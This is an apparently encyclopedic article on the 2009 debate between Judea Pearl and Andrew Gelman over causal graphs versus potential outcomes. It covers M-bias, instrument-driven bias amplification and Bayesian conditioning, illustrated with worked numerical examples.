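# Judea Pearl and Andrew Gelman's debate on causal inference

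## Potential outcomes, causal graphs and the letters that started the debate

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what an action would change, such as whether a drug makes patients recover, rather than whether patients who take it happen to recover more often. Judea Pearl and Andrew Gelman have argued about it in public since July 2009, mostly on Gelman's blog and on Pearl's at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Their argument continued an earlier one between Pearl and the Harvard statistician Donald Rubin over whether correcting for too many variables can do harm.

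Pearl is a computer scientist who in the 1990s developed a way of writing causal assumptions as diagrams. Rubin works with potential outcomes, a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, it went largely unnoticed until Rubin formalised it in the 1970s. Gelman, a Bayesian statistician at Columbia University, was Rubin's student. He had used potential outcomes since a 1990 article with the political scientist Gary King on incumbency advantage, the extra votes a candidate gets for already holding the seat. He and Rubin are also co-authors of the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*. In his first post on the dispute, *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (2009), Gelman called one of the textbook's chapters "pretty much my translation of Rubin's ideas".

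### One drug in two notations

A patient who may or may not receive a drug has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if she would recover with the drug and 0 if she would not, and Y(0) is the same for recovery without it. The effect of the drug on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both values, so researchers estimate the average effect over many patients. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, which makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, so the difference between their recovery rates estimates that effect. Outside a trial, researchers must assume ignorability, which means that among patients with the same values of the measured variables, who gets the drug is independent of Y(1) and Y(0).

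Rubin valued the notation because it makes a researcher define the quantity before estimating it. In a 2010 article that The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda)* quotes at length, he traced the habit to his training in physics. He also insisted on separating "the science", meaning all the potential outcomes and background variables, from the assignment mechanism, the process that determines which potential outcome researchers observe. Gelman similarly said he liked the framework because it pushes researchers to think hard about what they are trying to estimate.

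In an invented example, half of 200 patients have a mild form of a disease and half a severe form, and doctors give a drug to 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. Mild cases recover 90% of the time with the drug and 80% without it. For severe cases, the rates are 60% and 40%. The drug raises the recovery rate in both groups, yet only 66% of treated patients recover, against 72% of untreated ones, because most of the treated patients have the severe form. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. Adjusting for it means comparing treated and untreated patients within each level of severity, which gives gains of 10 and 20 percentage points, and then averaging those gains, which gives 15. Survey statisticians call the averaging step poststratification when the weights come from a target population. In a population where 80% of cases are mild, the same two estimates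 average to 12 points.

With fifty measured variables instead of one, most of the cells in such a comparison would be empty. In 1983 Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum proposed comparing patients on a single number, the propensity score, which is the probability that a patient gets treated given her measured variables (here 0.2 for mild cases and 0.8 for severe ones). If ignorability holds given all the measured variables, it also holds given the score.

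Pearl would begin the same problem by drawing it, with arrows from severity to the drug, from severity to recovery, and from the drug to recovery. As Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, explained, the assumptions lie in the arrows that the researcher leaves out, since each omission is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another. Behind the drawing stands a set of equations in which every variable is some function of the variables with arrows into it, plus an independent disturbance. To represent an intervention, Pearl deletes the equation that used to determine the treatment, puts a fixed value in its place and leaves the other equations alone. He wrote this as set(x) in 1995 and later as do(x). In the example P(recovery | drug) is 66%, the rate among patients who took the drug, while P(recovery | do(drug)) is 75%, the rate if everyone took it. With S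 for severity, the formula that leads from the data to the second figure is

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s),

which is adjustment again. The two notations meet at this point: Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, notes that P(Y = y | do(x)) is the probability that the potential outcome under x equals y. Whether that makes them interchangeable for a working researcher is a matter on which he and Gelman would disagree.

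The graph also provides a test for which variables to adjust for, which Pearl named the back-door criterion. A set of variables passes if none of them is an effect of the treatment and together they block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. If a set passes, the treatment's effect is identified, which means that the causal assumptions and unlimited data would determine its value. Estimation is the next step, in which the effect is calculated from the available data.

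Several kinds of variable other than confounders come up throughout the debate. If the drug lowers blood pressure and lower blood pressure speeds recovery, blood pressure is an intermediate outcome, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect under study. A discount voucher sent to patients at random would be an instrument, because it affects who takes the drug, affects recovery only through the drug, and shares no causes with recovery. A collider is a variable that two others cause. Researchers cannot distinguish these kinds from the data alone; they also need outside knowledge about what causes what. Pearl points out that an intermediate outcome is associated with both treatment and outcome, just as a confounder is, so any definition of confounding in terms of associations would include it.

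### The M-structure

Adjusting for a collider, a common effect of two variables, can create an association between them even if they are independent. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, give the example of a lawn sprinkler on a timer, which runs regardless of rain. Anyone who finds the grass wet on a sunny day will infer that the sprinkler has been on, because once the grass is known to be wet, evidence against rain is evidence for the sprinkler.

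The trouble for medical research comes when the collider is a pre-treatment variable, fixed before anyone assigns the treatment, so that it looks like an ordinary background characteristic. The standard case is

X ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y,

where X is the treatment, Y the outcome and Z something the researcher has measured, while U1 and U2 are hidden and independent of each other. With the two hidden causes drawn above the other three variables, the lines form a letter M.

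Suppose U1 is anxiety about one's health, which makes people ask for the drug, and U2 is frailty, which slows recovery. Z records whether the patient visited a clinic last year, and anyone who is anxious or frail (or both) will have done so. Let each trait occur in half of 400 patients, independently. Anxious patients take the drug with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2; frail patients recover with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.8. The drug does nothing at all. On average the data then look like this:

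| Visited a clinic | Took the drug | Patients | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 180 | 104 | 58% |
| Yes | No | 120 | 56 | 47% |
| No | Yes | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| No | No | 80 | 64 | 80% |

The plain comparison correctly shows no effect, since 120 of 200 treated patients recover and so do 120 of 200 untreated ones. Among clinic visitors, however, the drug seems to raise recovery by 11 points. Visitors who were not anxious must have gone because they were frail, and most visitors who did not take the drug were not anxious. As a result, 100 of the 120 untreated visitors are frail, compared with 100 of the 180 treated ones. Averaging over visitors and non-visitors leaves an apparent benefit of about 8 points for a drug that does nothing. Matching on propensity scores does not remove this bias, because the score is 0.6 for visitors and 0.2 for everyone else, which sorts patients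 into the same two groups. More data would not help either, because the error, known as M-bias, is a failure of identification. The links in the example are deliberately strong, and the size of the bias in real studies became part of the dispute.

### The exchange in *Statistics in Medicine*

In 2007 Rubin published an article in *Statistics in Medicine* on designing observational studies to resemble randomised trials. He advised researchers to use propensity scores, based on background variables, to find treated and untreated groups that looked alike, and to do this before seeing any outcomes. The article left open which background variables, if any, researchers should leave out, and the usual advice was to leave out none. Rosenbaum had written in his 2002 textbook *Observational Studies* that there is "little or no reason to avoid adjustment for a true covariate", meaning a variable that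 describes subjects before treatment. The quotation appears in this form on Pearl's blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, but in his 2009 polemic Pearl quoted it as "no reason", omitting "little or".

The advice has a sensible rationale, since any common cause of treatment and outcome must come before the treatment, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. A researcher who adjusts for everything measured before treatment will therefore adjust for every measured confounder without having to know which variables are confounders. The back-door criterion requires knowledge of the causal structure, and *Principles of confounder selection* observes that researchers must often choose covariates without much of that knowledge.

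In 2008 the epidemiologist Ian Shrier wrote to the journal, using the M-structure to ask whether propensity score methods could increase bias compared with making no adjustment at all. According to Pearl, Rubin replied that the terminology confused him and repeated that he did not find graphs helpful. In *Propensity scores and M‐structures*, the Swedish biostatistician Arvid Sjölander (2009) credited Rubin with clarifying several aspects of propensity scores but noted that he had not discussed Shrier's question. Sjölander concluded that these methods do induce a bias in the M-structure.

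Pearl had reached the same answer in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score* (Pearl, 2008), a letter he posted on his blog on 6 December 2008. He explained the mechanism in Rubin's vocabulary. Treatment can be ignorable before adjustment but not within levels of the propensity score, because the score balances only the measured variables. An imbalance in the hidden variables can lie "dormant" in the crude comparison and cause bias only after adjustment. He added that the score is a purely probabilistic quantity, so in a very large sample it must produce the same bias as direct stratification on the same variables. Choosing those variables therefore takes causal knowledge, which no property of the score can replace. The blog version calls the M-graph an "extreme" example of the problem, which Pearl changed to "simple" in the journal version, *Remarks on the method of propensity score*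 (Pearl, 2009).

In 2009 the journal published letters from Shrier, Sjölander and Pearl, and Rubin answered them together. He granted that two independent variables can become dependent once one conditions on a third, and said this was well known. He denied that it mattered much, comparing the balance required to a cone standing on its tip, and gave gender as an example of a variable that it would be foolish to leave out. Ding and Miratrix quote a fairly mild sentence from his reply: "typically, the more conditional an assumption, the more generally acceptable it is". The word "typically" allows for exceptions such as the M-structure, where ignorability holds with no covariates and fails once one conditions on Z. The trouble came from Rubin's unqualified statement that it was neither Bayesian nor scientifically sound to avoid conditioning on some observed covariates, a practice he called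 "nonscientific ad hockery".

Rubin's reason was that Bayesian analysts should condition on all observed values. Rohde (2019), in *A Bayesian Solution to the M-Bias Problem*, calls this the standard Bayesian position and defends it: an analyst who builds a full probability model that includes the hidden causes can condition on Z and still recover the average effect that Pearl gets by ignoring Z. This supports the principle but does little to defend the practice Shrier had asked about, because someone who puts Z into a propensity score and matches on it has no model of U1 and U2, and gets the 8 points. Rubin stood by his position in his 2010 article, where he cited his reply to the letters as showing the "bad practical advice" that causal graphs can stimulate. The Incidental Economist reproduces the passage.

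Pearl replied to Rubin in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (2009), a UCLA technical report written that May. A notice on its first page said that it "may spoil the youth" and was seeking an enlightened editor. Pearl argued that Rubin's example of gender proves nothing, because in most studies nothing else in the model causes gender, so it cannot be a collider. He also argued that M-bias follows from the arrangement of the arrows, whatever their strengths, and so does not require a numerical coincidence. He conceded that a pure M-structure "may indeed be rare in practical studies" but maintained that fragments of one are common, and he picked seat-belt use from Rubin's own list of covariates in a smoking study as a likely case. He held that causal knowledge is part of the prior information a Bayesian must respect, and that it is sometimes a reason not to adjust for a variable,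 as statisticians already accepted for intermediate outcomes. He also criticized the potential-outcomes notation. He thought it makes ignorability so hard to judge from what people know about a problem that researchers assume it to justify a method they have already chosen.

Pearl sent the report to Gelman and asked for a discussion on his blog. He proposed four questions, which Gelman printed on 5 July 2009 at the head of his first post:

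- Is an analysis that relies on graphs "less principled" than one that does without them?
- Can adding a covariate to the analysis ever make confounding bias worse?
- Does M-bias matter to working researchers, or is it only a curiosity for mathematicians?
- Does a Bayesian have to condition on every measurement at hand?

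## The 2009 dispute over adjusting for every pre-treatment variable

The argument ran from 5 to 22 July 2009, and that September Pearl (2009), in *Recent Activities in Causality*, called its outcome a "provisional resolution (truce?)". It began with seat-belt use, the first covariate in Rubin's table for the effect of smoking, which appeared in a 2007 article that drew on his work for the American tobacco litigation. Pearl reasoned that wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor lung disease but reflects two kinds of attitude. Attitudes to social norms may influence whether a person smokes, and attitudes to safety and health may influence their susceptibility to lung disease. If the two are independent, seat-belt use is the collider in the middle of an M-structure. Pearl put insurance type, arthritis, club membership and home ownership, all from the same table, in the same class. He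 allowed that the independence might not hold exactly, but thought that adjusting would probably add bias anyway.

Gelman answered on 5 July, in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*. He said he did not fully understand the criticism, but he took it to mean that several biases in a messy study may happen to offset one another, so that removing one makes the total bias worse. He could believe this happens but was wary of making it a principle. "I'd rather control for all the pre-treatment predictors that I can," he wrote, and then deal with any remaining problems.

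That reconstruction describes a different problem. In a pure M-structure, the unadjusted comparison has no biases that could offset each other, and only adjustment introduces bias. Gelman came closer when he suggested that leaving a covariate out might approximate a fuller model that includes both the covariate and the hidden causes. Rohde later worked out that analysis. Gelman also thought it "weird" to analyse seat-belt users and non-users separately, but adjusting for seat-belt use means comparing smokers with non-smokers within those two groups. He added in the comments that a judge sometimes decides which variables an expert witness may use, so the tobacco study might not be the best example.

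### Two coins and a bell

Pearl wanted an example no one could dispute, so he used two fair coins and a bell that rings if at least one lands heads. A researcher has a huge number of records of both coins and the bell, and wants to know the effect of the first coin on the second. Comparing all the tosses correctly shows no effect. Among the tosses when the bell rang, however, the second coin lands heads every time the first lands tails, but only half the time when the first lands heads. Heads on the first coin therefore seems to lower the chance of heads on the second by 50 percentage points. To get an M-structure, Pearl let the first coin determine the treatment and the second determine the outcome. The bell can ring before anyone gets the treatment, so a researcher who adjusts for every pre-treatment variable will adjust for the bell.

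In a follow-up, *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference*, Gelman replied that the example did not fit Rubin's framework, because in that framework decisions have causal effects and outcomes do not. This objection is fair for a tossed coin but does not apply to the second version, because letting a coin decide who gets a treatment is how a randomised trial works.

A reader later asked how a Bayesian would use the bell. Gelman said that an analyst who knew the whole story would have nothing left to estimate. An analyst with only the records could see that the coins were independent but could not talk about causation "without further assumptions". He found the problem "too context-free" to say more. Another commenter said that a Bayesian, like someone with a graph, assumes that the bell is irrelevant, because the records alone cannot distinguish coins that set off a bell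 from a bell that influences coins. Pearl had been saying for years that causal conclusions need causal assumptions, so the two sides disagreed less on this point than it seemed.

Joseph Delaney, a commenter who used causal graphs in his own papers, had a more practical doubt. M-bias requires two strong hidden causes, and he could not see how a researcher would know the structure was there without discovering both.

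### How large the bias is

A linear model makes the size of M-bias easy to calculate. Let every variable have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the treatment X have no effect on the outcome Y. Write a and b for the strengths of the arrows from U1 to X and to the collider Z, and c and d for those from U2 to Z and to Y. Ding and Miratrix showed that a regression of Y on X alone then gives the correct answer, 0, while a regression that also includes Z gives

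−abcd / (1 − a²b²).

If all four arrows have strength 0.5, this is −0.0625/0.9375, or about −0.067. A treatment with no effect then appears to lower the outcome by 0.067 standard deviations for each standard deviation of treatment. The bias is small because its numerator is the product of four fractions, and it shrinks quickly as the arrows weaken, to −0.008 at strength 0.3 and −0.0016 at 0.2.

This calculation assumes that U1 and U2 are independent, which is a strong assumption about what are often two traits of the same person. If their correlation is ρ, the unadjusted regression has a bias of adρ, and the adjusted one has a bias of

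ad[ρ(1 − b² − c² − bcρ) − bc] / [1 − a²(b + cρ)²].

With all four arrows still at 0.5, the two formulas give:

| Correlation of U1 and U2 | Bias without adjusting | Bias after adjusting for Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.067 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | −0.034 |
| −0.3 | −0.075 | −0.109 |

With arrows of this strength, adjusting begins to help once the correlation passes about 0.18, and at −0.3 it makes the bias worse.

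Ding and Miratrix thought the two kinds of attitude were probably positively correlated in the seat-belt case, since income and family background would shape both. They also pointed out that a person's attitude to safety probably affects smoking, which adds an arrow that Pearl had left out. If that arrow is included and all the arrows are equally strong, adjusting for seat-belt use always leaves less bias than not adjusting. Phil Price, a commenter on Gelman's blog, had drawn a similar graph in July 2009, in which a single taste for risk leads to unworn seat belts, smoking and other dangerous habits. Seat-belt use in his graph is a stand-in for a hidden confounder, so leaving it out discards useful information. Whether to adjust for it therefore depends on whether one thinks there is one underlying trait or two unrelated ones.

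The case for adjusting is even stronger if the collider is also a confounder, with its own arrows into treatment and outcome. When all six arrows have strength 0.2, Ding and Miratrix found a bias of 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. They also cited simulations by Liu and colleagues, in which M-bias was small in most of 178 scenarios unless the collider had a very strong association with the hidden causes. Ding and Miratrix concluded that adjusting for all pre-treatment covariates is reasonable in linear systems, except in extreme cases.

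Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their analysis but concluded the opposite, that indiscriminate adjustment is likely to cause appreciable bias. Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, confirmed some of Ding and Miratrix's results, but also tried a wider range of values and found combinations under which adjusting does as much harm as failing to adjust does under other combinations.

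Later researchers have mostly continued to view the bias as real but usually small. In *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025) summarise the research as suggesting that M-bias may not be a serious problem unless the dependencies are strong and non-linear. They also constructed an extreme example with such dependencies. Its collider takes the value 1 when exactly one of two hidden coin tosses comes up 1, and adjusting for it makes an average effect of 16 percentage points appear to be about 6. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, advises adjusting only for pre-treatment variables that are direct or indirect causes of the treatment or the outcome, which excludes the collider in a pure M-structure. Pearl was right that the bias exists, and the evidence favours Rubin on its usual size,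 but it does not support Rubin's claim that leaving out an observed covariate is unscientific.

### Instruments

Adjusting for an instrument worsens bias more dependably. An instrument is also a pre-treatment variable, and it affects the treatment, so it falls under the advice in Gelman and Rubin's textbook to include, if possible, all variables that affect treatment assignment.

Suppose a company randomly sends patients discount vouchers for a drug that does nothing, and a hidden confounder affects both the dose a patient takes and the outcome, each with a strength of 0.5. In the standardised linear model, the unadjusted bias is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the vouchers account for half the variance in dose, adjusting for them divides this bias by 1 − 0.5, which doubles it to 0.5. The vouchers create random variation in dose, much as an experiment would. Comparing patients with the same voucher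 removes that variation, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of what remains.

*Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) extends this result from linear models to a wide class of other models, but also gives cases where an instrument does not amplify bias. An instrument can amplify bias only if some confounding remains after adjusting for the other covariates. Otherwise, including it only makes the estimate less precise.

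Researchers cannot detect this bias amplification from the data, because an instrument has the statistical properties they normally look for in a confounder. Pearl made this point in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) and added that predicting the treatment more accurately increases any bias that remains. This is a problem for anyone who judges a propensity score by how well it predicts treatment. Adjusting for a confounder can also increase bias if the confounder is only weakly related to the outcome. In one example in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adjusting for such a confounder blocked a confounding path but still increased the bias by about 65%.

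### Averaging two effects that the data cannot identify

Gelman's firmest disagreement with Pearl was over subgroups. Pearl had written that in an M-structure the overall effect is identifiable but the effect within each level of the collider is not, so a Bayesian has no obligation to estimate the subgroup effects and average them. Gelman replied that one certainly can estimate and average them. He said that an unidentified effect has a wide posterior distribution, but the uncertainties in two such effects can cancel when the analyst averages them. He called Bayesian regression and poststratification the part of the discussion where he was "most truly an expert". When Pearl said that the correct thing was to ignore the subgroups, Gelman wrote that he "completely, completely" disagreed.

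The algebra supports him. Suppose that two groups are equally large, that their effects are b₁ and b₂, and that the overall effect is 0.10. Then b₂ = 0.20 − b₁. If the first effect is 0.30, the second must be −0.10, and if the first is −0.20, the second must be 0.40. Either effect can be as uncertain as one likes while the average stays at 0.10. A commenter named Corey gave Pearl the general formula,

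var(b₁ + b₂) = var(b₁) + var(b₂) + 2 corr(b₁, b₂) sd(b₁) sd(b₂),

which comes to zero if the two variances are equal and the correlation is −1.

But the correlation of −1 depends on the equation b₂ = 0.20 − b₁, which an analyst can use only if they already know that the overall effect is 0.10. In an observational study, that requires assuming that treatment is ignorable without any covariates, which the M-graph implies. If the analyst instead estimates the two effects separately and gets independent posteriors, each with a standard deviation of 0.20, their average has a standard deviation of 0.14, and very little of the uncertainty cancels.

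In the invented clinic data from the previous section, an analyst who assumes ignorability within clinic visitors and within non-visitors finds effects of 11 points and 0, which average to 8. Another analyst, who assumes ignorability for the patients as a whole, finds an average effect of 0 and concludes that any total effect on the 300 visitors is offset by an opposite total effect on the 100 others. Both use all the data and average correctly, but the second is right because of a causal assumption that cannot be derived from the 400 records.

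Gelman had allowed for something like this when he wrote that if the uncertainties do not cancel, the analyst needs some additional "prior" information. Pearl thought the whole problem lay in that information. But on 14 July he conceded the algebra, admitting he had not known that Bayesian methods could extract an identified average from two unidentified subgroups. He said he was still waiting to see the coins-and-bell example worked out that way.

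### Conditioning and adjusting

Pearl and Gelman also disagreed about adjusting for intermediate outcomes, but here they came closer to agreement. In his first post, Gelman had said that a Bayesian may control for an intermediate outcome and then "suitably postprocess" the results to recover the causal effect. Pearl replied that one may also add 17.5 to any number, as long as one remembers to correct the mistake later. He said that including an intermediate outcome in a propensity score causes an error that can be fixed only by redoing the estimation without it. Gelman agreed about propensity scores and called his own remark too vague. He also corrected his account of Rubin, who does not forbid using variables measured after treatment but objects to treating them as ordinary background covariates, because researchers observe only one of each patient's two potential values for such a variable.

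Gelman generalised this point in *Rubinism* on 10 July. A Bayesian sets up a probability model for everything in the problem and then conditions on everything observed. He thought Pearl was confusing this with "including on the right-hand side of a regression equation". Gelman's example was a 1996 article in which Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Rubin condition on an intermediate outcome and arrive at something close to an instrumental-variables estimate. They do not suggest using the intermediate outcome as a regression predictor, or putting either that variable or the instrument into a propensity score. The model has to specify each variable's role, and Gelman was happy for this to be done in words, algebra or graphs.

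Corey objected that Pearl means "conditioning" literally. Pearl's equations contain only conditional probabilities and assume no particular form for them, so regression cannot be the issue. Corey was right about the equations. In an M-structure, the adjustment formula Σ P(y | x, z) P(z) gives a wrong answer whether the researcher estimates its terms by regression, matching or counting.

Gelman's distinction holds up if stated slightly differently. The conditional probabilities in Pearl's formula help define the quantity the researcher is estimating, whereas a Bayesian conditions on data to learn about that quantity, whatever it is. The statistician Larry Wasserman had said much the same after Gelman's first post. He said that the question was how to write the causal effect in terms of the joint distribution, and had nothing to do with whether to condition on data. Rohde's Bayesian analysis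 can therefore use Z and still agree with Pearl's.

### The resolution

Pearl thought the post of 10 July settled the matter in his favour. On 14 July he quoted Gelman's sentence "Conditioning depends on how the model is set up" and concluded, with some irony, that Rosenbaum must have "really meant" to exclude instruments and colliders when he saw little or no reason to avoid adjusting for a pre-treatment covariate. Gelman, likewise, must have meant to exclude variables that act like instruments when he recommended including all variables that affect the treatment. In Pearl's view, almost all such variables act like instruments. He asked for help in telling researchers this, because he said they were putting everything they could find into their propensity scores for fear of being called "unprincipled".

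Gelman replied that "unprincipled" was an unfortunate word and that he and Pearl seemed close to agreement. He agreed that Rubin would not put an instrument or an intermediate outcome into a propensity score, and called it unfortunate if other people did. But he thought Pearl was still mistaken in believing that Rubin excludes these variables from the analysis. According to Gelman, Rubin wants them in the model in an appropriate way, just not as regression predictors.

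Gelman was conceding more than he acknowledged, because an instrument is a pre-treatment variable, and nine days earlier he had wanted to control for every pre-treatment variable he could. But he had not conceded everything Pearl asked for. Pearl's list of problematic variables included colliders, and Gelman's reply on propensity scores mentioned only instruments and intermediate outcomes. He had still not said whether a researcher should leave out the collider in an M-structure, the question Shrier had raised in *Statistics in Medicine*.

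On 15 July Pearl drafted a statement for himself and Gelman, which he reprinted the next day in *Resolution is Fast Approaching* (Pearl, 2009). It has three parts. In the first, on propensity scores, he wrote that "we agree" researchers should screen variables before using them and exclude the troublemakers ("repeat: excluded"), though how to spot them is a matter of taste. In the second, on Bayesian analysis, he wrote that a researcher who has correctly modelled the science need not exclude anything in advance, although leaving out irrelevant variables such as colliders does no harm. He described the status of intermediate variables and M-bias as still open. In the last part, he noted that other methods can make good use of instruments and intermediate variables. For example, if smoking causes cancer through tar in the lungs, measuring the tar can allow researchers to estimate the effect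 of smoking even when unmeasured confounders affect both smoking and cancer.

The version that Pearl published on 22 July kept the draft's three parts but was milder. He replaced "We agree" with a statement about what everyone thinks and removed the instruction to exclude troublemakers. He now wrote that such variables are hard to identify in practice, that most available measurements reduce bias, and that researchers should approach adjusting for as many as possible "with great caution". He added that in a Bayesian analysis even irrelevant variables may be worth including, for instance because they carry information about missing data, though they can also slow computation or make the results more sensitive to model errors. He now included M-bias, which the draft had left open, under these considerations.

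The July draft ended with the question "Shall we both sign on this resolution?" Gelman's signature does not follow it, and the later text appeared under Pearl's name alone. Pearl wrote that he considered it a resolution because he had not heard any objection.

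## What causal graphs add to potential outcomes and hierarchical models

While debating covariates, Pearl and Gelman also argued about whether Pearl and Rubin had two theories or one. In *On Theories and Approaches*, Pearl (2009) defined a theory as a set of mathematical constraints on what follows from given premises, and an approach as the way a researcher applies them. He held that he and Rubin shared a theory but differed in approach, and that if they gave different answers to the same problem, one of them had misapplied the theory or made an assumption the other had not.

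Pearl first writes down what he knows about the coins or the seat belts, as a graph or equations, and then uses the theory to work out what he can conclude. Rubin translates the problem directly into statements about potential outcomes, such as ignorability, which Pearl had already criticised as hard to judge.

The discount vouchers from the previous section show how to translate a graph into potential outcomes. Pearl's graph has no arrow from the voucher to recovery and no common cause of the two. In Rubin's notation, let Y(x, v) be a patient's recovery with dose x and voucher status v. The missing arrow becomes Y(x, 0) = Y(x, 1) for every patient and every dose, and the missing common causes become the assumption that vouchers are independent of the potential outcomes. In *Judea Pearl on Potential Outcomes* (2012), Pearl wrote of the two frameworks in general that "a theorem in one is a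 theorem in the other" and that every assumption can be translated too. He compared avoiding graphs to avoiding multiplication because one can always add instead.

Gelman did not doubt the theorem, but in the comments on *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference* he said it could not be correct "in a practical statistical sense". He compared it to a proof that dollars and yen are equivalent, to which he would reply that he can buy a $5 coffee anywhere but nobody will sell him one for 5 yen. The analogy is weaker than he intended, because currencies can be converted at an exchange rate, and statements in one notation can likewise be translated into the other. He made a better point when he guessed that some axiom of Pearl's did not fit the problems he worked on, though he could not say which.

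### Minimal and Full versions

In the same post Gelman split each theory into a "Minimal" and a "Full" version. Minimal Rubin means defining a causal effect as a comparison of potential outcomes. Gelman had found this useful in 1990, when articles defined incumbency advantage in different ways and confused the quantity with the formula for estimating it. Full Rubin means treating every causal problem this way, an approach he thought ran into difficulty with intermediate outcomes. Minimal Pearl means drawing causal relations as a graph and using it to find back-door paths and colliders. Full Pearl means handling every causal problem with graphs and the do-operator. Gelman said that Full Pearl "doesn't quite work for me", but he saw a good argument for it, since a compact notation lets researchers consider more variables than they can hold in their heads. He recommended that everyone, himself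 and Rubin included, use both Minimal versions.

Pearl answered that Full Rubin is a special case of Full Pearl, with graphs and structural equations removed. He compared removing them to banning compilers and making everyone program in machine language. Gelman replied that Full Rubin allows graphs, and that Rubin avoided them partly as a matter of taste.

The psychologist Keith Markus argued in *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals* (2021) that Pearl had shown his framework and Rubin's to be equivalent only in a weak sense. Pearl borrows Rubin's notation, interprets it within his own theory, and shows that the result agrees with that theory. This leaves open whether Rubin means the same thing by the notation. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger, in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks* (2022), rejected Markus's arguments that the frameworks differ in a stronger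 sense. Markus had compared one model from each framework, but Weinberger thought the test should be whether every situation that one framework can describe can also be modelled in the other.

When the unmeasured causes of two variables may or may not be related, a researcher using potential outcomes can leave the question open, while one using a graph must either rule the relation out or draw a two-headed arrow that allows for it. Weinberger did not think this made the frameworks unequal, since a suitable graph exists either way, but he granted that the arrow looks the same whether the researcher believes in a hidden common cause or is merely unsure. He also agreed with Markus that Pearl had not proved strong equivalence. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) states that the known equivalence is between the two formalisms and does not make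 any given pair of causal models equivalent.

Pearl therefore has good reason to say that graphs and potential outcomes can be used together without contradiction. But researchers cannot infer from the equivalence which notation will make an error easier to see, and the equivalence depends on interpreting potential outcomes as Pearl does.

### More than one way to change a variable

Gelman's first substantive objection was to the do-operator. He thought Pearl was assuming that each variable in a graph can be changed in a single well-defined way, while Rubin requires the researcher to say what changing it would involve. In *Causality and Statistical Learning*, a review of books by Pearl and others, Gelman (2010) gave schooling as an example. He would rather study the effect of a law that makes adolescents stay in school for another year, or of a payment that encourages them to, than "the effect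 of schooling".

Suppose that an extra year of school raises later earnings by 6%, but that pupils whom the law forces to stay resent it, which lowers their earnings by 4%. The law then raises their earnings by about 2%, while paying pupils to stay, if it causes no resentment, raises them by 6%. A graph with a single arrow from schooling to earnings can represent only one of these effects. Pearl's framework can represent both if the researcher adds a path from the law through resentment to earnings. The effect of do(schooling) is 6%, and the effect of do(law) is about 2%.

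The disagreement here is about consistency, the rule that if a person receives treatment x, their observed outcome is the one the model assigns to them under x. In Pearl's framework this rule is a theorem. Weinberger discusses a job programme that helps volunteers but might not help people whom officials force to attend. In such cases, Pearl responds that nobody should accept a model implying that the programme helps the people forced into it. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele prefers to treat consistency as an empirical assumption and judge it case by case, so that a researcher who has studied only volunteers need not take a position on anyone else. Consistency is a plausible candidate for the axiom Gelman could not identify. A more detailed graph can fix the problem, but only if the researcher knows which detail is missing.

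Each repair also makes the graph larger, and Gelman complained about the resulting "proliferation of nodes". He admitted that Rubin's framework has a similar problem, because studying several treatments at once multiplies the potential outcomes, which had always confused him.

Pearl had a good reason to want effects defined without reference to a particular intervention. In the comments on Gelman's post *Causal mediation* (2016), he pointed out that before anyone can control cholesterol, researchers may want to know how much of diet's effect on heart disease goes through it, because the answer helps them decide whether to develop a way to control it. Any drug they developed might have side effects, so its benefit could differ from the original estimate. In his essay, Gelman found it helpful to think about specific treatments, but allowed that one could argue the do-operator is the more realistic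 way to understand the world.

### No true zeroes

Gelman states his second objection most fully in the same essay, writing that "in social science, there are no true zeroes". He argues that anything that could plausibly have an effect has one, even if it is small. For example, he had no interest in testing a model in which social class affects voting through party identification but not directly.

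Gelman mainly criticized software meant to learn a causal graph from data. When two variables are associated but become independent once a third is held fixed, such software leaves out the arrow between them. Gelman discussed an example from the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, in which intelligence and social status are associated but become independent given beer consumption. According to Sloman, beer consumption either lies on a causal chain between the other two, in one direction or the other, or causes both. Gelman did not see why only one of these could be true. An experiment showing that beer affects intelligence would not rule out an effect of intelligence on beer drinking. He also doubted that such independence ever occurs in social data, except by design or because a sample is too small to distinguish a weak dependence from zero.

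He allowed some exceptions. A randomised design can create true independence, and genes on different chromosomes may have essentially independent effects. People also cannot react to information they do not have, so a shopper who cares only about the total price of apples will not respond to the share that goes in tax.

This objection is strong against causal discovery in social science, but weaker against graphs that researchers draw from what they already know. Pearl's claim that seat belts do not affect lung disease is qualitative and comes from knowledge of seat belts and lungs, so nobody needs to estimate a coefficient of exactly zero to support it. A researcher who doubts such a claim can add the arrow and check whether the effect is still identified. Potential outcomes have the same problem, since ignorability outside a randomised trial is also an exact independence assumption.

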